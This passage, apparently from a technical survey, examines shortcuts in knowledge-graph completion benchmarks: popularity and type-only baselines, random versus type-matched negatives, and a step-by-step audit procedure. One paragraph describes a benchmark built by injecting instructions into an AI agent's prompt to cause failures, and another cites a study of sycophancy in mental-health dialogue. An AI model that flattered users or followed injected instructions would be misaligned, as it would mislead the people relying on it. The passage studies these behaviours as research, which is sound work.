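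Every score depends on at most one triple, which contains the query entity. The baseline never follows a path of two or more links, so it can't apply a rule such as "a film has the same genre as its prequel". Learning the rules and answering all the queries took less than six minutes per benchmark on an office laptop.

### Results on 27 benchmarks

Meilicke and colleagues compared the baseline with ULTRA and with the best earlier models, using the scores published in the paper that introduced ULTRA. The comparison covered the FB and WN benchmarks and ILPC, the Wikidata benchmarks with new relations, and two groups derived from NELL-995, a graph that a program extracted from text. ULTRA gets its "zero-shot" scores without training on the benchmark's own training graph. The table gives average MRRs in per cent. Its first column of scores comes from a companion page hosted by the University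 of Mannheim, which reports an ablation, a test of part of the method alone.

| Benchmarks | Popularity alone (P1) | Full baseline | ULTRA, zero-shot | Best earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New entities** | | | | |
| WN v1 to v4 | 2.6 | 55.9 | 57.5 | 64.0 |
| FB v1 to v4 | 19.9 | 48.7 | 49.7 | 47.7 |
| NELL v1 to v4 | 29.5 | 63.6 | 57.6 | 46.4 |
| ILPC-S and ILPC-L | 17.7 | 28.6 | 29.6 | 10.0 |
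| **New entities and relations** | | | | |
| FB-25 to FB-100 | 27.0 | 36.2 | 39.5 | 16.6 |
| WK-25 to WK-100 | 16.6 | 25.1 | 25.3 | 15.2 |
| NL-0 to NL-100 | 25.6 | 36.6 | 39.7 | 29.1 |

The baseline beat the best earlier model on 23 of the 27 benchmarks. The exceptions were the four WN versions, where the earlier models led by 7 to 10 points. The baseline did better than zero-shot ULTRA on ten benchmarks and worse on 17, and its average MRR was only 0.6 points lower. The baseline and ULTRA differed by less than five points on 23 benchmarks.

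Meilicke and colleagues write that the baseline had the best result on five benchmarks, beating even a version of ULTRA trained further on each one. Their tables show it leading on six: the four NELL versions, NL-100 and WK-100. The lead on NL-100 is only 0.3 points, so the discrepancy is minor.

The count of 23 wins also depends on which earlier models one includes. Anil, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion with GNNs and Rules*, combined a rule learner with NBFNet, a neural network that passes information along paths from the query entity. The rules divide the candidates into plausible and implausible, and NBFNet ranks those within each group. The combination scored 46.8%, 52.1% and 49.2% on FB v1 to v3, against the baseline's 46.7%, 51.6% and 49.0%. These are effectively ties, but including them would turn three of the baseline's narrow wins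 into narrow losses. On the NELL versions, the baseline is still ahead by 9 to 24 points.

### How much popularity explains

If the frequency bias explained the baseline's success, popularity alone should score nearly as well as the full baseline. It often does on the benchmarks with new relations, where P1, which uses only popularity, achieves about 83% of the full baseline's MRR on FB-100 and 77% on NL-100. On FB v1 to v4, it achieves about 40%, and on the WN versions almost nothing.

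Ranking by popularity alone scores about 20% on FB v1 to v4, far less than on the profession queries, partly because each test triple yields two queries. "What is this person's profession?" has a few common answers, but "Who is a comedian?" doesn't, since most people appear in only a few profession triples. The split is extreme on NELL v1, where popularity alone ranks the right answer first for exactly half of the 200 queries and scores nothing on the rest. This is probably because one side of each test triple is always the most common entity, while the other side never occurs with the relation among the known facts. The graph has only 225 entities, and Ott and colleagues could not find 50 wrong candidates for some of its queries, so at least one query must have more than 170 right answers.

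Personalized PageRank (PPR) ignores the relation, whereas popularity ignores the query entity. Shomer and colleagues examined several possible shortcuts and judged PPR by far the most severe. But popularity has the higher Hits@10 on all ten ILPC, FB-25 to FB-100 and WK benchmarks. On FB-100, it reaches 48.5%, compared with 22.2% for PPR and 37.1% for the best supervised model that Shomer and colleagues listed. PPR scores higher on FB v1 to v4 and the WN versions. On WN v1, it reaches 77.1%, compared with 4.5% for popularity. The two groups of researchers used different evaluation code, which could treat ties differently, but most of these gaps are too large for that to matter much. Testing only one of the two heuristics would therefore miss the stronger shortcut on many of these benchmarks.

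The ablation covers only inductive benchmarks, so it doesn't show how well popularity alone would do on all the queries of FB15k-237 or the other parent datasets. Meilicke and colleagues have demonstrated the increase in detail for one relation, in one direction. Their explanation should apply to any relation with a few shared answers, but the size of the effect on a whole benchmark is unknown.

### Why the baseline works on WordNet

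On WN v1, popularity alone has an MRR of 1.8% and the full baseline has 64.6%, so nearly all of the score must come from the other patterns. P2 and P3 are unlikely to add much because, like P1, they can only predict a particular entity that already occurs as an answer to the same relation, and few answers in WordNet recur often. P4 doesn't have this limit because it takes its answer from a direct link to the query entity.

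The obvious P4 rule for WordNet reverses a symmetric relation. This shortcut remained in the parent dataset, WN18RR, where *Predicting Semantic Relations using Global Graph Properties* (2018) tested the rule by itself and reported an MRR of 35.3%. Neural networks can learn the rule too. *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (2024) extracted logical rules from networks trained on WN v1, including the reversal of two symmetric relations.

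The leak arises when the builder holds out individual triples at random after cutting the graph by entity. WordNet records symmetric links in both directions, so a triple can land in the test set while its reverse stays among the known facts. In WN v1, 1,618 of the inference graph's 1,991 triples remain as known facts, so the reverse of a symmetric test triple has about an 81% chance of being among them. The entity cut did not create this signal, because both triples of a pair contain the same two entities and the cut keeps or removes them together. A random split causes the same defect in WN18RR itself.

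The sampling may have made the signal stronger, however. In *A\*Net and NBFNet Learn Negative Patterns on Knowledge Graphs*, Betz, Stelzner and colleagues (2024) ran a more powerful rule system, with longer paths and learned weights, on WN18RR and got an MRR of 50.4%. The one-step baseline scores higher on WN v1, v2 and v4, between 58.9% and 64.6%. If most of its score comes from reversing triples, a larger share of symmetric triples could explain the difference, but a smaller number of candidates could not, because the rule puts the right answer first in a graph of any size.

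For reversal alone to produce 64.6% on WN v1, about 79% of the test triples would have to be symmetric (0.646/0.813). The true share is probably lower, because other rules must answer some queries. In WN18RR, the share is a little over a third, mostly from "derivationally related form", which accounts for 1,074 of the 3,134 test triples. Ott and colleagues found that the mix of relations differs between the WN versions. WN v3 consists mostly of relations whose tails come from a small set, such as countries or regions. It also has the highest popularity score of the four, 6.3%, and the lowest baseline score, 37.7%. Counting the symmetric triples in each inference graph and in WN18RR would show how much the sampling changed their share.

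### What the trained models add on WordNet

The earlier models' lead on the WN versions suggests that they learned something the baseline can't express. Betz and colleagues identified one possibility in WN18RR. In its training graph, each word has at most one hypernym, so an entity that already has one can't be the answer to a query such as hypernym(?, colour). The baseline's rules can only raise an entity's score, so they can't exclude entities that already have a hypernym.

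On hypernym queries with the head missing, the rule system of Betz and colleagues had an MRR of 12.9%, compared with 27.4% for NBFNet. Adding one feature that records whether a candidate already has a hypernym raised the rule system's score to 23.8%. When they gave each right answer a false extra hypernym, NBFNet's score fell to 8.8%, compared with 22.7% when they instead added a triple with a different relation.

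These experiments used WN18RR, but the same regularity could explain part of the earlier models' lead on its inductive versions. The benchmark's builders did not introduce the regularity, so a model that uses it has learned something real about WordNet. But using it requires checking only the candidate's own links, so even the earlier models' lead on WordNet is uncertain evidence that they reason over longer paths.

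### Direct links returned on the Freebase versions

P4 may also explain part of the baseline's score on FB v1 to v4, where the full set of rules more than doubles the score of popularity alone. The repair that kept directly linked entities out of FB15k-237's test triples doesn't apply to these versions, so P4 can give right answers on them.

NBFNet's settings fit this account. One training option hides any direct links between the two entities of a training triple. The standard configuration for FB15k-237 turns this option on, and Betz and colleagues found that it teaches the model to lower the scores of directly linked candidates. Anil and colleagues got their best results on the inductive versions with the option off. But nobody has measured how much of the baseline's score comes from P4 alone.

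### Whether the baseline may learn from the inference graph

Meilicke and colleagues defend taking the baseline's statistics from the inference graph, even though an inductive model is supposed to learn from one graph and apply its knowledge to another. They argue that all inductive methods read the inference graph when they make predictions, usually by running a neural network over it. ULTRA even begins by summarising how the graph's relations connect to each other.

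The reply is sound as far as leakage is concerned. A system in real use would have the known facts available, and the baseline never uses the held-out triples. There is still a difference between the methods, because a neural network's parameters are fixed before it reaches the inference graph, while the baseline calculates all its confidences there. Results from Anil and colleagues suggest that this matters. They used AnyBURL, the same rule learner that Meilicke and colleagues used, but learned the rules on the training graph. They allowed paths of up to four links and left out rules that name particular entities, which they considered irrelevant to the inductive task. The average MRRs in per cent were:

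| Benchmarks | Longer rules from the training graph | One-step rules from the inference graph |
|---|---|---|
| FB v1 to v4 | 36.2 | 48.7 |
| WN v1 to v4 | 45.7 | 55.9 |
| NELL v1 to v4 | 40.8 | 63.6 |

The one-step rules did better on all 12 benchmarks. The gap is only about four points on WN v3 and v4, as expected if the main rule there is reversal, which involves no specific entity and works on any graph. This doesn't explain the 25-point gap on WN v1.

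The baseline is meant to show that a high score on these benchmarks doesn't require transferring knowledge between graphs. It doesn't transfer knowledge itself, and Meilicke and colleagues say they don't consider it a suitable method for doing so. A similar score for ULTRA doesn't prove that ULTRA relies on the same frequencies.

### Continued use of the benchmarks

Researchers still report results on these benchmarks. *Reification as a Transferable Vocabulary* (Pradel, 2026) turns every fact in a knowledge graph into a node, so that a standard neural network can process any graph without special components for relations. Pradel trained one such network for 30 minutes on the training graph of FB v1 and tested it on 40 inductive benchmarks, including all 27 that Meilicke and colleagues used.

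Pradel's network averaged an MRR of 54.6% on the 12 FB, WN and NELL versions with familiar relations. ULTRA's published average is 54.9%, and Pradel lists four later models that average between about 55.7% and 58.0%. The one-step baseline averages 56.1% on the same 12 benchmarks, which would place it among these later models. On the 13 benchmarks with new relations, the baseline averages 32.9%, slightly below Pradel's network at 33.2% and ULTRA's published 35.2%. The baseline also stays close to ULTRA on most of the replacement benchmarks that Shomer and colleagues made by partitioning graphs.

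Small differences in such comparisons mean little, because ULTRA's scores vary between implementations. Pradel reran the released version of ULTRA and got 59.3% on WN v1, compared with the published 64.8%, and 48.4% on WN v4, compared with 61.1%. On both benchmarks, the baseline scores slightly below ULTRA's published results but clearly above Pradel's.

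## Generating wrong answers: how random negatives reward recognising the type of an entity

The builder of a ranking benchmark also has to supply wrong answers to rank against the right ones, because a knowledge graph records only true facts and a fact missing from it may still be true.

Benchmark builders usually generate wrong answers by random corruption. They take a true triple such as speaks(anna, french), replace its head or tail with an entity picked at random from the whole graph, and label the result false unless the graph contains it. Very few entities are languages that Anna speaks, so that label is nearly always correct. But a random replacement for french is likely to be something like a film or a river, which a model can reject by recognising that the answer must be a language, without knowing anything about Anna.

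Safavi and Koutra (2020), who introduced the Wikidata benchmark CoDEx, accept random corruption for training, which needs many negatives. They argue that random corruption is a poor way to evaluate a model, because the negatives it produces are rarely plausible.

### What a ranker that knows only types would score

A graph might have 3,000 entities, 120 (4%) of them languages. For the query speaks(anna, ?), a ranker that uses only entity types puts the languages in random order above all other entities.

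Suppose the right answer is ranked against 49 random negatives. On average, about 1.9 of these (49 × 119/2,999) are languages, so the right answer usually ranks in the first three. It can fall out of the top ten only if at least ten of the negatives are languages, which happens about once in 50,000 queries. If the right answer is instead ranked against all the other entities, it is equally likely to be at any of the first 120 positions, so Hits@10 is 10/120.

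| Candidates | Languages among them | Hits@10 | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer and 49 random entities | About 3 | Over 99.9% | 0.66 |
| All 3,000 entities | 120 | 8.3% | 0.045 |
| Right answer and 49 other languages | 50 | 20% | 0.090 |

The last row is the chance level for 50 candidates, since knowing the type doesn't help if every candidate has it. MRR is lower than Hits@10 in the first row because one or two competing languages can push the right answer out of first place.

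The result depends on how common the type is. If a fifth of all entities had the right type, 49 random negatives would include about ten of them, and the ranker would sometimes place the correct answer outside the top ten. Random negatives are therefore a harder test for queries about people in a graph made up mostly of people.

### Why 50 candidates became the standard

The small candidate lists in inductive benchmarks go back to Teru and colleagues, who ranked each test triple among 50 random negatives. According to Ott and colleagues, they did this because GraIL, which processes a separate subgraph for every candidate, was too slow for longer lists. FB v3 has 2,501 entities and 865 test triples, which make 1,730 queries, so ranking every entity for each query means processing about 4.3 million subgraphs. This took Ott and colleagues ten hours. With 50 candidates per query, the number drops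 to 86,500.

Most later papers copied the protocol, including those on NodePiece and NBFNet, two methods that don't need a separate subgraph for each candidate. Some papers also follow Teru and colleagues in reporting the area under the precision-recall curve, using one random corruption for each test triple. Ott and colleagues consider this equally flawed. In the example above, a classifier that accepts every triple with a tail of the right type would accept all the true triples and reject about 96% of the corrupted ones, giving it an accuracy of 98%.

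### A baseline made of type rules

To test how far types alone would go on the real benchmarks, Ott and colleagues built a baseline that infers an entity's type from the relations it takes part in. Most of its rules have the form "an entity that occurs in relation b can also occur in relation h", with separate versions for heads and tails. If X_b and X_h are the sets of entities that occur in the relevant positions of the two relations, then

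confidence = |X_b ∩ X_h| / |X_b|.

In the paper's small example graph, all three countries with a recorded capital also have a recorded currency. The rule that a country with a capital can have a currency therefore has a confidence of 3/3. Ten places have a recorded location, but only three of them are capitals, so the rule that a located place can be a capital has a confidence of 3/10.

For each query, the baseline gives every candidate the confidence of its best matching rule. It ignores the query entity, so its ranking of possible spouses, for example, is the same for every person. Popularity ranking also ignores the query entity, but it ranks candidates by how often each has been an answer. The type rules don't name specific entities, so the baseline can learn them on the training graph and apply them to entities outside it.

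The table gives the baseline's average Hits@10 in per cent:

| Benchmarks | 50 candidates | All entities |
|---|---|---|
| FB v1 to v4 | 93.8 | 30.0 |
| NELL v1 to v4 | 88.3 | 28.4 |
| WN v1 to v4 | 24.0 | 0.7 |

With 50 candidates, the baseline ranked first of 14 methods on the FB versions and third on the NELL versions. By MRR, it ranked only seventh on FB and thirteenth on NELL, as one would expect of a method that can find the right type but can't choose between entities of that type.

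Even against all entities, it scores 30.0% on the FB versions, where chance is below 1%. Some types probably have so few members that the right answer reaches the top ten anyway. The score is lower on the larger graphs, falling from 35.1% on v1 to 21.1% on v4.

The baseline fails on most WordNet versions because WordNet's entities are word senses, joined by very general relations such as "hypernym". Almost any noun can have a more general term, so knowing the relation does little to narrow down the type of entity the answer must be. The exception is WN v3, where the baseline scores 59.0% with 50 candidates because most of the tails come from a small set.

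On the other three versions, the baseline scores between 8.7% and 14.5%, below the 20% expected from random guessing. One possible reason is that many candidates tied and the evaluation counted ties against the baseline. Another is that the held-out triple was often one of the few that would have revealed the answer's type, since WordNet has only about two triples per entity.

### Type-matched negatives and the new order of models

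Ott and colleagues then used the same rules to make harder negatives. For each query, they remove the known true answers and sort the other entities into three groups by confidence: at least 0.75, from 0.25 up to 0.75, and below 0.25. They draw 50 negatives at random from the first group and move on to the next only if it runs out. If the rules yield too few entities, random ones fill the remaining places. Taking the 50 entities with the highest confidence could let one rule dominate, so that every negative for a query about cities might be a capital.

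When the fact is that Oasis is an indie rock band, the negatives for the genre include pop rock, hip hop and death metal, and the negatives for the artist include Katy Perry and AC/DC. A model can no longer succeed just by recognising that the answer is a genre or an artist.

The type-matched lists also help to explain why the order of the models changed when Ott and colleagues ranked all entities. One clear reversal involved NodePiece, a neural model, and AnyBURL, the rule learner discussed above. The table gives their average Hits@10 in per cent:

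| Model and benchmarks | Random negatives | Type-matched negatives | All entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| NodePiece, FB v1 to v4 | 92.6 | 59.3 | 45.0 |
| AnyBURL, FB v1 to v4 | 75.3 | 66.1 | 58.4 |
| NodePiece, WN v1 to v4 | 82.7 | 75.1 | 49.2 |
| AnyBURL, WN v1 to v4 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 68.7 |

On the FB versions, NodePiece led AnyBURL by 17.3 points with random negatives but trailed it by 13.4 points when all entities were ranked. AnyBURL was one of five methods that overtook NodePiece. Switching from random negatives to all entities lowered NodePiece's score by 47.6 points and NBFNet's by 25.7, and NBFNet had the highest average with all entities ranked.

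Ott and colleagues suggest that NodePiece benefits from types because it describes an entity mainly by the relations directly attached to it. The results on the FB versions support this, since NodePiece lost 33 of its 48 points there when the negatives changed from random to type-matched, although the number of candidates stayed almost the same. On the WordNet versions, it lost only about 8 points at that step and another 26 when the list grew to all entities. Types can't explain most of that second loss, so a small candidate list also hides other weaknesses. The WordNet comparison is less certain because the type rules work poorly there and many of the "type-matched" negatives may be close to random.

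Type-matched lists take little enough compute for slow models such as GraIL, but they still let a model use popularity as a shortcut. Within each confidence group, negatives are drawn without regard to how common they are. If the right answer to a profession query is "actor" and the negatives are 50 random professions, ranking by popularity will still put "actor" near the top.

### The null model and negatives drawn by popularity

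A longer random list doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Douglas, Simkin and colleagues (2021), in *What is Learned in Knowledge Graph Embeddings?*, examined ogbl-wikikg2, a benchmark of about 2.5 million Wikidata entities that ranks each right answer against 500 random negatives. About 250 of the entities are languages. The expected number of languages in a random list is therefore

500 × 250 / 2,500,000 = 0.05.

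For about 95% of queries about the languages someone speaks, the right answer is the only language on the list. Across the whole test set, only about 10% of items have at least one negative of the right type.

To measure the effect, Douglas and colleagues used what they call a null model, which scores a tail t for a relation r by

P(t | r) = number of training triples with relation r and tail t / number of training triples with relation r.

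This is popularity ranking expressed as a probability. It ignores the head entity but still reached an MRR of 0.23 on the tail queries. Languages alone contributed about 0.10 of this, partly because the test set contains unusually many languages. Douglas and colleagues also trained an embedding version, RE, which learns vectors for relations and candidate answers but ignores the query entity.

They then replaced half of the random negatives with entities drawn according to P(t | r), so that common answers appeared often as wrong answers too. They also repeated both tests after replacing all relations in the graph with a single one. The table gives MRRs in per cent:

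| Model | Random negatives | Half drawn by popularity | Random, one relation | Half by popularity, one relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PairRE | 56 | 28.0 | 39 | 10.2 |
| ComplEx | 48 | 17.0 | 37 | 11.6 |
| DistMult | 44 | 11.0 | 45 | 14.3 |
| TransE | 44 | 13.0 | 37 | 6.4 |
| RotatE | 43 | 18.0 | 40 | 9.8 |
| RE (ignores the query entity) | 42.3 | 13.3 | – | – |

With random negatives, RE scores almost as high as TransE, DistMult and RotatE, which use the whole query. With the harder negatives, RotatE moves from last to second among the five full models, and only PairRE is clearly better than RE. The order changes much less on four smaller graphs, where the rank correlation between the two scores is about 0.9, compared with about 0.6 on ogbl-wikikg2.

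The last two columns show that random negatives reward more than recognising types. Without distinct relations, TransE can't distinguish a query for a language from one for a birthplace, yet it loses only 7 of its 44 points on random negatives. A random entity in such a large graph usually has little connection to the query entity, so favouring nearby entities works well. With the harder negatives, removing the relations halves TransE's score.

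Popularity gives a model little help in telling right answers from the half of the negatives drawn by popularity, because right answers also tend to follow the distribution P(t | r). Type-matched lists lack this advantage. However, rare entities seldom appear in the popularity-drawn half, so it is a weak test of whether a model wrongly favours obscure answers. A longer random list would avoid this problem, but Douglas and colleagues estimate that the language queries would need over 20 times as many negatives, or more than 10,000 per query.

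### Ranking every entity

Ott and colleagues recommend ranking all entities wherever possible, which removes the randomness of sampling and includes every entity of the right type. The extra computing time is small for embedding models but can be prohibitive for methods that process a subgraph for each candidate. Within a limit of roughly 12 hours per benchmark, they could not complete the full ranking for GraIL and its extensions on all the benchmarks.

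If a graph records entity types, an evaluation can rank only candidates of the right type. *A Systematic Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embeddings for Gene-Disease Association Prediction* (2025) does this, comparing genes with genes and diseases with diseases. But it also restricts the candidates to entities in its test set, so its scores depend on how many genes and diseases that set contains.

Popularity can still be a shortcut even when a benchmark ranks all entities. On FB15k-237, Safavi and Koutra ranked entities by how often they appear with the query relation and got an MRR of 23.6%, compared with 35.6% for the best embedding model they tested. In about 16% of the dataset's test triples, one entity accounts for at least half of the relation's heads or tails. For example, 78.4% of the answers to gender queries are "male". On CoDEx-M, where only 1.3% of test triples have such a relation,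 the same frequency ranking got an MRR of 13.5%, compared with 33.7% for the best embedding model.

Popularity averages 19.9% on the inductive versions, FB v1 to v4, slightly less than on their parent dataset. Cutting the graph by entity made a few professions far more common, but it doesn't seem to have raised popularity's score over all queries. The studies used different evaluation code, which may account for some of the difference.

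### Hard negatives checked by people

The most labour-intensive option is to find plausible wrong answers and have people confirm that they are wrong. Safavi and Koutra did this for CoDEx-S and CoDEx-M in four steps:

1. Five trained embedding models predicted tails for triples in the graph.
2. The researchers kept a prediction if it was in a model's top ten, had the same type as the true tail and was not in the graph.
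3. They labelled every remaining candidate by hand as true or false.
4. They drew the validation and test negatives at random from those labelled false.

One of the resulting negatives lists American English as an official language of Lesotho, where the official language is recorded simply as English. Another lists Vatican City as a member of UNESCO, though it is only a UNESCO World Heritage Site. Rejecting these requires specific knowledge of the entities, because their types are correct.

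Safavi and Koutra used the negatives for triple classification, in which a model labels each triple true or false, rather than for ranking. They compared these negatives with two kinds that are easier to produce: random tails, and tails drawn according to how often they occur as tails anywhere in the graph. The table gives percentage accuracy on CoDEx-M. The test sets have about equal numbers of true and false triples, so guessing would score about 50%.

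| Model | Random | By overall frequency | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 98.6 | 93.2 | 79.7 |
| ComplEx | 98.4 | 93.0 | 82.4 |
| ConvE | 97.9 | 93.4 | 82.6 |
| RESCAL | 97.7 | 92.1 | 81.8 |
| TuckER | 97.7 | 92.0 | 82.3 |

The scores on random negatives make the task look nearly solved, and they are close to the 98% that a type-only rule would get in the example above. TransE has the highest accuracy on random negatives and the lowest on hard ones. The models differ little from each other on either kind, but their accuracy falls by 15 to 19 points from random negatives to hard ones.

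Hand-labelling limits how large such a test can be. CoDEx-M has about 20,600 verified negatives, while the larger CoDEx-L has none. The labels are also imperfect. Two outside annotators checked a random 100 candidates and agreed with the researchers on 89.5% of them on average. In 81% of the disagreements, the researchers had labelled the triple true and the annotator false. The researchers were therefore cautious about calling a triple false. This is the safer direction because only triples they labelled false entered the test.

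### When a harder negative is true or depends on the model that made it

More plausible negatives are more likely to include correct answers. Suppose Anna speaks three languages that the graph doesn't record. In the example with 3,000 entities, a list of 49 random negatives contains on average 49 × 3/2,999, or about 0.05, of these languages. A list of 49 other languages contains 49 × 3/119, or about 1.2. A model loses marks if it ranks one of these three languages above the recorded answer, so a model that knows more about Anna may score lower than one that knows less.

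The type-matched lists and the negatives drawn by popularity do not prevent this, because they exclude only facts the graph already contains. Ranking all entities has the same problem, since the list includes all three languages. Human checking reduces the risk but requires information about each fact, which may be hard to find for obscure entities.

Negatives generated by a model also depend on that model's mistakes. The five models in the table above proposed the hard negatives, so the test concentrates on triples that at least one of them had wrongly ranked in its top ten. Some of the fall in accuracy therefore comes from how the negatives were selected. A new model with different weaknesses might do better because nobody searched for its mistakes. One could estimate this effect by testing each of the five models only on negatives that the other four had proposed.

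CoDEx also has a risk similar to the one in collections that take each class from a different source. Its true triples come from Wikidata, and its false ones come from models' predictions that people then filtered. If the models favour certain entities, a classifier could learn to reject those entities without checking the fact. Testing a classifier given only the relation and the tail would help show whether this happens.

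### What recent papers do

The June 2026 paper *Model Graph Inductive Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion* still uses random lists of 50 "for computational efficiency". Its model, MGIL, first records which relations enter and leave each entity, and gives entities with the same pattern the same starting vector. In the training graph of WN v1, 2,746 entities share just 128 patterns. Such a pattern comes close to describing the entity's type, although MGIL then refines the vectors using each entity's neighbours.

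MGIL's Hits@10 averages 93.2% on FB v1 to v4, slightly below the 93.8% of the type-only baseline under nearly the same protocol. MGIL beats the baseline on the NELL versions, 94.0% to 88.3%, and by much more on the WordNet versions, 80.9% to 24.0%. The FB results therefore give no evidence that MGIL does more than recognise entity types, but the WordNet results do, although MGIL still had only a short list of candidates to rank.

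The paper's results on the replacement benchmarks of Shomer and colleagues have a different problem. On the CoDEx-M version, it lists a Hits@10 of 70.1% for MGIL and 43.6% for NBFNet. The NBFNet figure is copied from Shomer and colleagues, who ranked all entities in their main comparison of existing benchmarks. If they did the same here, NBFNet's right answers were ranked against about 8,000 entities and MGIL's against 50. On one WordNet version, MGIL's Hits@10 is 75.9% and NBFNet's is 29.4%, but their MRRs are only 20.3% and 17.6%. One would expect this if much of the gap in Hits@10 came from MGIL's shorter list. The paper notes that the number of negatives may differ between methods but treats the comparison as meaningful.

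*PEARL* (2026), which uses a language model to choose informative paths through a graph, probably also ranks short random lists. It follows GraIL's evaluation setting, and the Hits@10 it reports for GraIL on NELL v3, 87.0%, is much closer to the 91.4% Teru and colleagues reported with random negatives than to the 33.6% Ott and colleagues got when they ranked all entities. If PEARL does use short lists, its scores can be compared with the type-only baseline's, and they are lower, at 72.6% against 88.7% on FB v1 and 86.3% against 95.4% on FB v3.

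*QORH* (2026), which learns rules about sequences of relations, also follows GraIL's evaluation protocol on benchmarks with new entities. Meilicke and colleagues consider sampled lists problematic and rank all entities instead. Scores published in the same year for the same benchmark may therefore not be comparable, though these papers are too few to show how common each practice is.

Some researchers now report a type-only baseline alongside their own models. *Automated Brick Schema Knowledge Graph Completion Across Buildings* (2026) predicts links between pieces of building equipment and includes a baseline that uses only each item's class, scored on the same candidates as the trained models. On one dataset, this baseline's F1 score for finding links is 0.255, barely above the 0.208 for random scoring, while the best trained model reaches 0.824. Recognising classes therefore explains little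 of the trained model's success on that dataset.

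## Auditing a benchmark for shortcuts, step by step

An audit applies the two-part test for a planted shortcut. Steps 1 to 4 check whether a rule that lacks the information the task requires scores well, and steps 5 and 6 check whether the construction procedure created or strengthened the rule's signal. Step 7 covers the statistics. Most steps need only the released data, but step 5 also needs the parent dataset or the raw data, and step 6 needs the construction code or a description detailed enough to recreate the code.

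### Step 1: Write down what the task should require

The auditor lists the parts of the input and predicts which ones a solver needs. In knowledge-graph completion, these parts are the query entity, the relation and the known facts. If all three matter, a ranking made without the relation, or without the query entity, should score poorly. Writing the prediction down before testing helps, because an auditor can find an innocent explanation for almost any score afterwards.

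*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) applies this to benchmarks in which a language model, the judge, reads the log of an AI agent's failed run and names the step that caused the failure. In one log, the agent says a book is ready to be placed, but only an earlier step shows that it never found the book. A judge should therefore have to compare steps, and a program that looks at each step separately should do badly.

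*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) sets a much stricter requirement. It defines a competency problem as a task in which no single feature, such as the presence of one word, makes any label more likely than another, and argues that tests of language understanding should meet this condition because meaning comes from how words combine. "Amazing" usually appears in positive film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear in negative ones. A system for sorting real reviews can reasonably use the word, but a test of understanding should control for it. The auditor has to state which purpose the benchmark serves, because statistics can't determine it.

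### Step 2: Run partial-input baselines

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the usual procedure for a trained baseline. The auditor reduces every training and test example to one part of the input, trains a new model from scratch on the reduced training set, and tests it on the reduced test set. Training from scratch matters because a model trained on complete inputs may fail on partial ones just because they are unfamiliar.

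Xu and Gao trained a simple word-based classifier that scores each step of a log separately. On 311 runs from one agent system, ALFAgent, it found the faulty step every time, while the language model GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8% of runs after reading the whole log. They also found that the faulty step is the last one with written reasoning in 310 of the 311 runs, so a simple rule can locate it without reading the text. The benchmark's builders had created each failure by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then letting the run continue, and in ALFAgent the later steps contain no written reasoning.

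Builders can run such checks on their own data. *Auditing Stealth Sycophancy in Mental-Health Dialogue* (2026) reports several for its benchmark, which labels parts of conversations as harmful, productive or neutral. A classifier that used only construction records, such as the source dataset and the template family, reached an F1 score of 0.9946, averaged over the classes. A model under evaluation wouldn't normally see those records, so it is more worrying that a classifier using only single words and word pairs from the text still scored above 0.92.

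Large language models can take a partial-input test without any training. *DSGym* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave them data-analysis questions but withheld the data files. Performance fell by 86.8% on the benchmark DAEval, but only 44.4% on DiscoveryBench and 40.5% on QRData. Some QRData questions are multiple-choice, so lucky guesses account for part of the remaining performance. *DSGym* marks a question as solvable by a shortcut if at least three of five models answer it correctly without the files. This rule doesn't separate planted shortcuts from memorised answers or informed guesses.

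A high score from a partial-input baseline also doesn't show that models with the complete input ignore the part the baseline lacks. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tested models on items whose context had been edited so that models without it would fail. Models with the complete input still answered most of these items correctly. The paper therefore treats a successful partial-input baseline as a warning that calls for further tests.

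### What a failed partial-input baseline leaves open

A low score is even easier to misread. Feng and colleagues constructed a version of SNLI, the sentence-pair dataset discussed above, with a code word in each sentence. The two code words together determine the label:

| | B in the second sentence | D in the second sentence | F in the second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in the first sentence** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
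| **C in the first sentence** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **E in the first sentence** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so neither code word alone gives any information about the label. A baseline that sees only one sentence therefore can't use the code, but a model that sees both can get every answer right without understanding either.

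Feng and colleagues then looked for a milder version of this in the real SNLI. A classifier given only the second sentence was right on 70.1% of items. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the items the first classifier got wrong (4.5/29.9). They call the extra word an artifact because it looks useless to people. In one example, "camera" helps the classifier decide that "The young boy is crying" is a contradiction, apparently because children near cameras in the training data are usually smiling. Some of these nouns may carry a little real evidence, so the 15% is not purely a measure of artifacts.

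The reverse triples in WN18 and FB15k are a similar case. The rule that exploits them uses the query entity and the relation to find a known fact that links the entity to the answer. A baseline without the query entity can't find that fact, and one without the relation can't distinguish it from the entity's other links. An audit therefore also needs rules that use the whole input without reasoning about it.

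### Step 3: Run untrained heuristics

For a knowledge graph, at least five heuristics are worth running. The table shows how each one scores a candidate c for the query r(q, ?):

| Heuristic | Score of candidate c | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | Number of known triples that contain c | q and r |
| Popularity | Number of known triples r(x, c), for any x | q |
| Type | Confidence of the best rule that an entity with c's relations can be an answer to r | q |
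| Distance | Personalized PageRank (PPR) of c from q, or the shortest path between them | r |
| Reversal | 1 if a known triple restates r(q, c) through a reverse or duplicate relation, otherwise 0 | Nothing |

All counts must come from the known facts, never from the held-out triples. The heuristics should rank the same candidates as the trained models, with ties counted against the heuristics. Head and tail queries need separate scores, because an average can hide a heuristic that succeeds on one side and fails on the other.

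Each heuristic tests for only one signal, and closely related heuristics can give very different results. Shomer and colleagues checked whether degree was a shortcut because earlier work had found that models do better on entities with many links. Across 11 datasets, the degree heuristic's Hits@10 was on average 84% lower than the best model's, while PPR's was 31% lower.

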